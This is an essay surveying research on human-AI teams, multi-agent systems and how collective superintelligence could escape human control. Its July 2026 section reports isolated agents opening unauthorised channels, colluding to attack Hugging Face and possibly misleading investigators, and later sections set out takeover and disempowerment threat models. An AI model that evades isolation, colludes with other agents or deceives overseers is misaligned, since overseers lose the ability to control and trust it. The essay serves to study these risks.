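*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest survey of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, so using the stronger of the two alone would usually have given better results. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's AI models existed.

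When participants chose between fixed options, people working with AI performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination performed 0.19 standard deviations better. Only 34 results concerned creation, and that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine detail to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

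Who was better at the task mattered even more. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone, and where the AI was better, the combination lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one of the studies, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, and with the AI they scored 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, and with the AI they scored 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, each time AI improves, it overtakes people at some tasks, and their involvement then makes the results worse instead of better.

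The survey left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone. Licklider had those tasks in mind when he argued for a partnership, so the survey's results count against many ordinary uses of AI advice but not against his main idea.

More recent studies have used language models and found much the same. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online. Choosing between the human and the AI answer according to how confident each was gave 69.3 per cent accuracy, against 68.9 per cent for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so combining their answers could add little. On the questions where the model was least confident, people who saw its two most likely answers scored 38.3 per cent and the model 37.7 per cent, a difference of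 less than one question in a test of 122.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found more room for improvement, partly because they looked for tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Their 3,957 questions included whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 per cent, but they often failed on different questions, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would have scored 78 per cent. People's errors also overlapped less with each model's than the two models' errors did with each other. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, because a second opinion is most useful from someone who makes different mistakes.

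The researchers then gave the panels help from AI. Some panels saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. Others worked with Google's Gemini, which divided each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The published figures let us estimate *c*, how often a panel was right when the model alone was wrong, and *f*, how often a panel was wrong when the model alone was right.

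| Panel | Model alone (*a*) | *c* | *f* | Panel's score | Model accuracy at which the panel stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 65.3% | 36.7% | 24% | 62.5% | 61% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 65.3% | 20.6% | 16% | 61.7% | 56% |
| Tasks divided by Gemini | 63.4% | 21.8% | 11% | 64.5% | 67% |

Only the panels working with Gemini beat their model, by about one point, and a slightly better model would erase that lead unless the panels improved too. With either kind of help, people changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but they also corrected far fewer errors. This was not a randomised trial, and the comparison may be a little unfair to the panels because, on two of the eight question sets, the models could search the web when they worked alone but not when they helped people.

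Professionals, like online volunteers, tend to follow a machine's wrong advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong advice. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully than recruiters with a worse one. So *c* may fall as machines improve, which would make a human checker useless sooner than the formula predicts with a fixed *c*.

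Letting software decide whom to trust has not solved the problem either. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, data and confidence measure. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. The insurer's plan to show its handler only doubtful claims depends on software making this decision well.

At least one study found a clear improvement over AI alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers showed people the evidence an AI had found but hid its reasoning and verdict. These people took over the cases where the AI was unsure, and the combination was right 91.3 per cent of the time, against 87.7 per cent for the AI alone, which removed more than a quarter of the AI's errors. The researchers warned that the arrangement has to change as the AI improves if such gains are to last.

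### Chess

Chess players have worked with machines long enough to show how a partnership can change. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov lost much of his advantage because machines did the calculation for both players.

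In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people enter with any combination of players and computers. Several grandmasters took part with strong machines, but two American amateurs using three computers won. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters, but they were very good at comparing programs and making them search the important positions more deeply. They contributed a sense of when to trust which machine, which the routing software in the recent experiments lacked.

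Mixed teams were still winning freestyle events in 2014, but chess programs kept improving. The best now have ratings more than 600 points above any human player's. With a gap that large, the weaker side can expect about 3 per cent of the points, although the comparison is rough because programs and people mostly play in separate competitions. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly every game now ends in a draw. If people still improve on their programs' moves, the improvements seldom change the result.

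In chess, people seem to have clearly helped for about ten years, the shorter of Licklider's two guesses. But chess is probably a draw when both sides play well enough, so a very strong program leaves almost nothing to improve. Medicine and engineering have no apparent limit of this kind. Freestyle entrants also used different computers and programs, so the tournaments didn't measure exactly how much the people contributed.

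### Research and software

Research ideas are harder to judge than chess moves, which may give people a longer-lasting role in research than in chess. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, during six months of work by the company's own researchers, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's agents were not yet working alone on most tasks of that length. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't have worked alone, because nobody repeated the tasks without the interventions. A researcher might step in to rescue an experiment or just because she is impatient. OpenAI also used software to judge which tasks had succeeded.

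In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what agents could do with almost no help. They chose the central questions of two unpublished papers so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

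The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, a task nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to fail at. Both reviewers still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

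The agents could ask another AI to review their drafts, and in up to fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. A person might have made the paper acceptable by proposing a better experiment, but would have told the agents little new by only pointing out faults.

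Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a repeat of one test, but AI companies have released stronger models since. The original authors had also spent months on their questions, so the study didn't compare people and machines given equal time. It also didn't include a team of people and agents working for six days, which would have tested most directly what people add.

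Software companies provide evidence from ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had ordered engineers to double their output with AI. Output, measured by the number of code changes each engineer completed in a month, rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with experience. After ten months the company had roughly reached its target, although in stricter comparisons AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. In an earlier trial, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, AI tools from early 2025 made 16 experienced developers 19 per cent slower.

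These developers did better than they had before, but the study can't show that they did better than the AI. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the changes, and people's main contribution was increasingly to decide what to build and check the result. The checking suffered as each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did.

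Yet developers didn't have to undo or repair a larger share of the changes afterwards. Perhaps much of the human review had caught few errors, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. The damage may also take longer to appear, for example as code that nobody understands well enough to modify. He and colleagues can't settle this with the measures they had, but a manager who looked only at those measures would see little reason to hire more reviewers.

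Something similar is happening in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For changes that did, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor removes that gap. But for "fleet operators", developers who direct many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

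### Which human roles competition would preserve

People in a human-machine system can improve its answers, set its goals or hold legal authority over it. One person often does all three, but competition affects each role differently.

Competing firms will keep people who improve a machine's answers only while the improvement is worth more than it costs. The handler who raised accuracy from 90 to 90.5 per cent prevented one net error in every 200 claims. If an error costs the insurer £2,000, her checking is worth £10 a claim, so at £30 an hour she has to finish each one within 20 minutes. Many insurers would let her go well before the model became so accurate that her changes made its answers worse. They might also let her go too soon, because the £2,000 includes only the insurer's losses. If she mostly prevents wrongful refusals, her employer may not think she is worth her wages, even if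 her work is very useful to claimants.

This role could last longer where people have information that machines lack or where the work is open-ended, as in the rejected research papers. But the evidence doesn't show that machines will still need people for it at any particular future date.

Setting goals covers two different jobs, and one of them is answering difficult questions, as a research director does when she chooses which experiment to run next. A laboratory whose AI chose better experiments than she did would have an advantage over one that relied on her. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says that, for now, people set its research priorities and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. But plans are short, so the amount of text is a poor guide to who makes the decisions.

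Choosing an enterprise's purpose takes no special ability. An owner can insist that her insurance company treat claimants generously even if she knows nothing about insurance. No machine can outperform her at wanting what she wants, so competition gives her no reason to hand over this choice. But competition does limit her options. If generosity raises her premiums and customers buy on price, she will have to give up either the goal or the company. She also needs a way to check whether the agents are being generous, which becomes difficult if only the agents read the claims.

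Competition within a country threatens people's legal authority less than their other roles, because the law can hold every rival to the same requirement. For example, British companies must have at least one human director, and an insurer whose systems make better decisions than its directors gains nothing from this if it still needs their signatures. But firms can lobby to change such rules or move work to countries without them.

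A signature also guarantees only that a person is present. The reviewers who approved code without comment could have rejected it, and a director who approves a thousand settlements in a morning has the same power over her agents. Her company would still legally be a human-machine system, but its abilities would depend almost entirely on how its agents worked together.

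## What groups of AI agents do that nobody planned

For a superintelligence to organise itself out of many agents, the group would have to gain an ability that its members lack on their own, without anyone planning it. Agents that work together don't necessarily achieve more than they would apart, and if they do, someone may have planned it.

Unplanned behaviour and added ability can occur separately. Suppose the insurer splits a disputed injury claim among three agents, one reading medical records, one the policy and one court rulings. If they reach a sound settlement that none of them could have reached alone, the group has an added ability that a manager planned. The agents might also start routinely praising one another's drafts, which nobody planned and which doesn't help the firm settle more claims.

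Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the condition for added ability as

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is how well agent *i* does alone, *g* is how well the group does, and *I* is the way its members interact. A group usually uses more computing power than a single agent, so the best comparison is with one agent that has as much computing power as the whole group. Suppose three agents each answer correctly 70 per cent of the time and make their errors independently. A majority vote is then right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4 per cent, of the time. A single agent that took the majority of its own three answers would do just as well, if its errors were also independent from one attempt to the next. If the three agents always made the same errors, the vote would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

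### Debates inside a single model

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this chain of thought works like a debate between several people. They gave 8,262 problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and logic to both models and to closely related models without the reasoning training. An AI judge counted four conversational behaviours in each text: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling different views.

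After allowing for the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1's output was about 35 percentage points more likely than that of a related model to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. These behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

To test whether the debate causes the better answers, the researchers intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and chose one that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They amplified this feature while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent.

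That is a large effect, but suppressing the feature lowered accuracy only to 23.8 per cent, which suggests that the unaltered model's success depended little on the feature. With the feature amplified, the model also checked its results nearly six more times per problem. Checking more often can help someone working alone too, so the gain may have little to do with conversation.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the conversational form itself helps. The researchers first taught some copies of a small model to imitate dialogues between invented characters, and others to imitate monologues about the same problems. Both sets of examples had correct answers. They then rewarded both groups for accuracy and for using a fixed answer format. After 40 steps, the dialogue group solved about 38 per cent of puzzles and the monologue group 28 per cent. With another small model, the gap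 had grown to 40 against 18 per cent by step 150. Even a model that had seen neither set of examples began to question and contradict itself more during training, although nobody rewarded this.

Whether any of this amounts to a society is a matter of interpretation. The researchers identified the "voices" by asking the AI judge how many perspectives a text contained and what personality each had. They tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it attributed the words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. But those debates all had more than one speaker, so the test doesn't show that the judge would find only one voice in a diary whose writer argues with herself.

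Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on the experiments, are less cautious. They write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the large models' advantage, although the researchers amplified the feature only in the small model. The debates seem unplanned and probably help. But nobody can run one of the voices alone to see how well it does, so the experiments can't show that a group outperformed its best member.

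### Adding agents to a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and their results were simply combined. The second had a coordinator, the third let every agent talk to every other, and the fourth did both. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

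| Task | Success of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The best teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average relative change was −0.3 per cent.

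Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read official filings, another can follow the news and a third can estimate the effect on the business. In Minecraft, a video game about building things, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, and used much of its budget on messages about a job that only the third agent needed to do.

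Teams tended to help less once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Human checkers similarly become less useful as a model improves. Teams may still be useful as models get better, because developers will also try harder tasks, on which a single agent still often fails. But the largest teams had only four agents, and the software and command-line tests used 20 tasks each, so the results provide little evidence about groups of thousands.

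Other work suggests that large groups also have trouble sharing information. If every agent talks to every other, a group of four has 6 pairs to keep informed, and a group of 50 has 1,225. A coordinator reduces the number of links but has to read all the reports. In the theory set out in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), *N* agents that each send a report of length *m* can overload the coordinator if *N* × *m* is greater than *W*, the amount it can read at once. If the coordinator can read 200,000 words at once and each report has 20,000, ten agents bring it to its limit, and an eleventh may make the group perform worse.

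*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as groups grew, and attributes this to duplicated work, too little variety among the agents and the effort of coordinating them. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026), a researcher at Microsoft Security, discusses Silo-Bench, a set of tasks that agents can solve only by combining information split among them. In more than 1,600 runs, the agents exchanged plenty of messages but often failed to combine what they knew. On the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more never succeeded.

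Cemri and colleagues, whose work Kim, Gu and colleagues draw on, catalogued 14 ways in which agent teams fail, in three broad groups. The instructions may be faulty, the agents may misunderstand one another, or nobody may check the result properly. In the insurer's case, a manager might not tell its agents the largest sum they may pay, two agents might each act as if the other had read the policy, or the last agent might send the payment without checking that the total was right. People in offices make all three kinds of mistake too, so organising a group well takes work whether its members are people or AI agents.

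Somebody chose how the teams were structured in all of these experiments. Researchers did so even for the teams that made the large gain in financial analysis, so that gain shows that working in teams added ability, but not that the agents organised themselves.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, comes closer to a natural test because its agents had no common task. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), the number later passed two million. News media around the world covered agents that appeared to found a religion about crustaceans, invent a private language and declare humanity obsolete.

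People were responsible for much of this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed, an average of 88 each. A security flaw also let people post directly as any agent.

Li estimated how many agents acted by themselves from the timing of their posts. The agents' software normally wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more, but a person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes its posts irregular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.18, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores about 1.3, although both average four hours. Of the 9,838 agents that had posted often enough to classify, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which suggests that they ran by themselves. Another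 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which suggests human influence, and the rest fell in between.

The method is rough, because an agent might post irregularly when it has nothing to say for a day, and one that posts regularly might be following instructions to promote a cryptocurrency. Still, none of the six viral episodes that Li traced clearly began with an agent acting alone. At one stage, four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments, so the number of comments was a poor guide to how many agents were taking part.

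Some order arose that nobody seems to have planned in detail. *MoltNet* (2026), which follows 148,000 agents over a month, describes agents that posted more after receiving many votes, adopted the customs of particular communities and objected when others broke them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many of the statistical patterns of human online communities among about 185,000 active agents. These may be cases of self-organisation. But the models had learned from a great deal of human conversation online, so they may have reproduced such customs rather than developed their own.

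*Form Without Function* (2026) concludes that the agents looked like a society but barely functioned as one, since they hardly ever argued or returned one another's attention. Strict changes to their instructions altered their behaviour overnight. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the agents were shallowly imitating human interaction or had a kind of social life very different from ours.

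Neither possibility requires the group to be more capable than its members. Li, Li and colleagues tested whether groups of agents outperform individual ones by having disguised agents post 2,158 very hard exam questions on Moltbook. Two of the models that commonly powered the site's agents answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent of the questions correctly when working alone. Discussions on the site produced the right answer to three questions, or 0.14 per cent.

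The main reason was that 98.4 per cent of the questions received no comments. On the 35 that did, the discussions produced 3 correct answers, while the two models working alone produced 5 and 7. In an easier test, the researchers posted 103 school arithmetic problems and spread the necessary facts over several comments. Ninety-three received no reply from other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempts to solve the rest were correct. Even when the researchers asked agents only to continue a count, 35 of 50 posts went unanswered.

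The exam result is therefore weak evidence about what two million agents could do if they tried. It is much better evidence that putting capable agents in one place is not enough to make them solve problems together. Evans and colleagues call Moltbook an "embryonic" glimpse of a future society of agents, but most agents there didn't reply, so they lacked the coordination that cells in an embryo already have.

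### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Simon's account of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is roughly 58 per agent, whereas most posts in the Moltbook tests received no reply. About 700 of the OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

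The agents divided the work, and one of them came to direct hundreds of others. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some accepted failing at their own tasks to help the group. But some agents refused to take part or challenged the rest, and others overwrote one another's work.

Nobody at OpenAI had asked for such a group, so the behaviour was clearly unplanned. There is also some evidence that the agents could do more together than alone. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes their goals as ones they could not have achieved individually, and Simon says the investigators judged that the group had reached milestones beyond any single agent. This makes the incident the best case so far of a group that was both unplanned and more capable than its members.

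This evidence is less conclusive than a controlled experiment, because nobody tested a single agent with the computing power of 1,200. Some of the group's success may have come from making so many attempts at once. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyze it. They warned that their analysis might overstate how well the agents coordinated, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

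Simon suggests that the July agents organised because they had a difficult task that mattered to them all, which the agents on Moltbook never had. This is plausible, but he points out that the agents in Silo-Bench also shared a task and still failed. The July agents also differed from those on Moltbook in their models, training and surroundings, so one incident isn't enough to tell which difference led them to organise.

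OpenAI says the habit of opening unauthorised channels grew out of training in which its models worked with other agents. In May, OpenAI agents doing unrelated research tasks had already begun to share answers on a disused public wiki, where they made about 17,000 edits. Both groups came from the same company, so the second case doesn't independently confirm the first, but it makes an accident less likely. If OpenAI is right, its engineers deliberately trained the agents to cooperate, and only the way the agents used that ability was unplanned. An insurer that trained its agents to work as a team might likewise find them helping one another to get around its spending limits.

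### What a superintelligent or evolving group would have to add

Even a group that organises itself and outperforms its members may be far from superintelligent. The July group worked on one kind of problem for a few days, and its success there doesn't show whether it could run a hospital or a research programme better than existing organisations do. It could also make large mistakes. Many of its agents believed that a scorer would read the record of their work to see whether they had cheated. They passed this belief on to one another and put great effort into acting on it, but Simon reports that nobody ever made such a check. When many agents rely on the same unchecked claim, their agreement is not additional evidence for it.

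To reach superintelligence, a collective would also have to keep making discoveries that lead to further ones. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, call this compounding innovation and think that groups are the most promising source of it, because each agent's discoveries change the problems that the others face. They found that systems of many learning agents typically settled into a stable pattern or kept repeating the same cycle. Today's agents are far more capable than the ones they reviewed, and in July some built on one another's results. But those agents stopped when their runs ended, so nobody saw whether the discoveries would have continued.

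The incident doesn't show selection across generations because, as Simon notes, each group dissolved when its runs ended, and no second group descended from the first. Within the July group, one agent did take over the work of the agent that had started the exchange, and useful habits spread by imitation. But some habits also arose several times independently. Agents with the same training may behave alike without inheriting anything from one another.

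A group's habits could outlive it if a developer trained later models on records of what successful groups had done. That would be breeding for teamwork, even if the developer did not intend it. To tell whether groups had begun to evolve, researchers would need records from a long series of them, showing how each organised itself and where it got its methods. It would be selection if later groups took their methods mainly from the earlier ones that had done best. Agents might also cooperate well because every group worked out the same methods again from its training, which would not be selection.

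## How the danger differs from that of a single superintelligent agent

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra when it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope, but nobody has that power over the insurance market. If superintelligence grew out of thousands of firms, AI agents and public bodies dealing with one another, there might likewise be no single system to test, correct or switch off.

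| | Single superintelligent agent | Superintelligent collective |
|---|---|---|
| What the superintelligent unit is | One AI system, perhaps running as many copies | A firm, market or network of people and AI agents |
| Where its goals come from | Training, which may produce goals that its developers didn't intend | Incentives, rules and its members' goals; it may have no goals as a whole |
| How fast it arises | Possibly within months, if it improves itself | Probably over years or decades, perhaps with a sudden jump |
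| What warning it gives | Test results, unless it hides its abilities | Many small changes, few of them alarming |
| Who could stop it | Its developer or a government, if they act early enough | Many actors, who would have to act together |
| What would have to be aligned | The goals of one system | The members, the incentives between them and the institutions around them |

The boundaries of a collective are hard to find. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls this the network identification problem. One app can belong to several AI networks that each use its data differently, and even specialists may not know every member. An insurer's app for estimating repairs might also serve garages, banks and rival insurers. Anyone trying to shut down a dangerous network would have to decide which of these belonged to it.

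A single agent would get its goals from training, and the danger is that those goals would differ from the ones its developers wanted. In a collective, incentives can have a similar effect. If every insurer earns more by settling claims slowly, claimants will wait, even if no person or agent in the industry wants them to.

A collective superintelligence could emerge at an accelerating pace, although people often assume that it would arise slowly and that a single agent would arise quickly, through Good's chain of self-improving machines. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of limited agents that can together do any task people routinely do. This is well short of superintelligence, but they think superintelligence might first appear in the same way. The network's skills could build up gradually, or they could improve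 suddenly when someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks to agents. A slow build-up can also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe.

Developers can test a single system before they release it, although a system that recognised the test might hide what it could do. A collective has no release date, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. They also suggest looking for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. An insurer that uses a network of agents could run part of the first check by giving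 its old cases to each agent separately, but that costs money and no customer is asking for it.

If a single agent turned out to be dangerous, its developer might stop it by shutting down a few data centres, unless it had already copied itself elsewhere. In a collective, thousands of people could each switch off only a small part, and a rival might take over that part's work the same day. A collective could also cause harm even if every member behaved well. For example, an insurer's agent and a hospital's agent could each serve its owner faithfully and still run up legal costs that neither owner wanted.

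### Whether a collective can have goals

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit consider a group an agent if it forms views about the world, has aims, and acts on its views to pursue those aims. Tomašev and colleagues use this account to distinguish firms from markets. A corporation, even a fully automated one, may have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. A market need not be an agent to achieve things that no participant could, because its prices combine the decisions of buyers and sellers who each have their own reasons.

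Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* shows how a group's views can differ from its members'. In one example, three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial, which the law requires if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant confessed under duress.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
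| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

If the judges vote directly on whether to grant a retrial, the appellant wins two to one. If they vote on each ground and then apply the law, neither ground gets a majority, so the court refuses a retrial that two of its three judges think the law requires. Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers on the two grounds and the retrial contradict one another.

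This needn't be rare. If each judge answered the two factual questions by tossing a coin, the two methods would disagree in 6 of the 64 equally likely sets of answers, or about 9 per cent. With a very large panel, the figure would approach 25 per cent.

With more conditions, a group can even reach a verdict that every member rejects. Suppose an insurer pays a claim only if the policy covers the damage, the customer reported it in time and the amount is fair. Three AI agents examine a claim, and each doubts a different condition, so all three would refuse to pay. But each condition gets two votes out of three, so a program that decides each condition by majority vote pays the claim.

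A group that has to be consistent from one decision to the next therefore can't always follow its majority. It may have to stand by its earlier rulings when most of its members would now decide otherwise, which is why Pettit thinks some groups have minds of their own. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no such break between groups' attitudes and their members'. It treats the puzzle as a problem of institutional design, which fits the insurance example well, since the result depends on a counting rule that somebody chose. But that rule can still defeat a safety check, because an inspector who questioned each of the three agents would wrongly expect the insurer to refuse the claim.

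Corporations resemble agents in a more worrying way when they defend their interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. A superintelligent corporation could presumably do this much better. A market doesn't campaign to defend itself, but it could be dangerous even without goals.

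### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about such a market. In outline, the main version in Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, goes like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that advises managers and soon does most of their work.
2. Companies that keep slower human management fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
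3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. With robot factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
4. One of them develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, machines replace almost all the web's workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that the companies are harming consumers.
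6. People eventually agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them too much to stop them.
7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. All three versions end the same way, and Critch calls the process robust and "agent-agnostic" because it continues no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different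 times. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than keeping just one of them away from the restaurant.

The comparison explains why aligning or closing one company might achieve little. But Critch wrote all three endings himself, so they aren't evidence that the process would be so robust in reality. The story also barely explains how plentiful production leads to ruin. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it should secure drinking water for them when they were running out. For the story to work, some companies' software would have to stop serving its owners at some point.

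That could happen without a rebellion. A board might meet its AI chief executive every week at first, then every month because weekly meetings slow the company down, and eventually only when something goes wrong. Each board might wish the others would slow down too. The software would still follow its instructions, but they would cover less and less of what the owners cared about.

How far competition would push boards to exclude people depends on what it costs to keep them involved. Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size and earn 10 per cent a year. One group reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent, while the other spends a tenth of its profits on people's needs and grows by 9 per cent. After 50 years, the second group still owns about 39 per cent of the total. But if waiting for human approval cuts its growth to 5 per cent, it owns only about 9 per cent. Feeding people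 would be cheap in a very rich economy, but having them supervise much faster machines could be expensive. Competition may therefore threaten people's control long before it threatens their food supply.

### An economy, a culture and a state that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people across a whole society could lose control in this way. They give two reasons why large systems serve people. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and cooperation, which limits how badly they can neglect people. In their view, this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

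In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Companies make what households want largely because households have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, much of the money now paid in wages would go elsewhere. An insurer that now sells policies to a million families might earn more by insuring data centres for other automated companies, and its product designers would gradually stop considering what families need.

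Kulveit and colleagues think people could stay well off in this economy while losing influence over it, which they call relative disempowerment. In a worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, machines would outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities.

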